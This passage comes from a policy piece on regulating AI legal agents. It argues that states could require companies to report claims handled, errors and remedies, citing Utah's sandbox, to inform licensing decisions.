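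A promise not to prosecute is quick to make and easy to withdraw. It might not stop a private suit like Nippon Life's, and it does not let an AI agent appear in court. It could still be useful if states required companies that wanted the protection to report how many claims their agents handled, what went wrong and what the companies did for the people affected. Utah already collects regular reports from the companies in its sandbox. A state that did the same for AI agents would have better evidence than complaints when deciding which agents to license.
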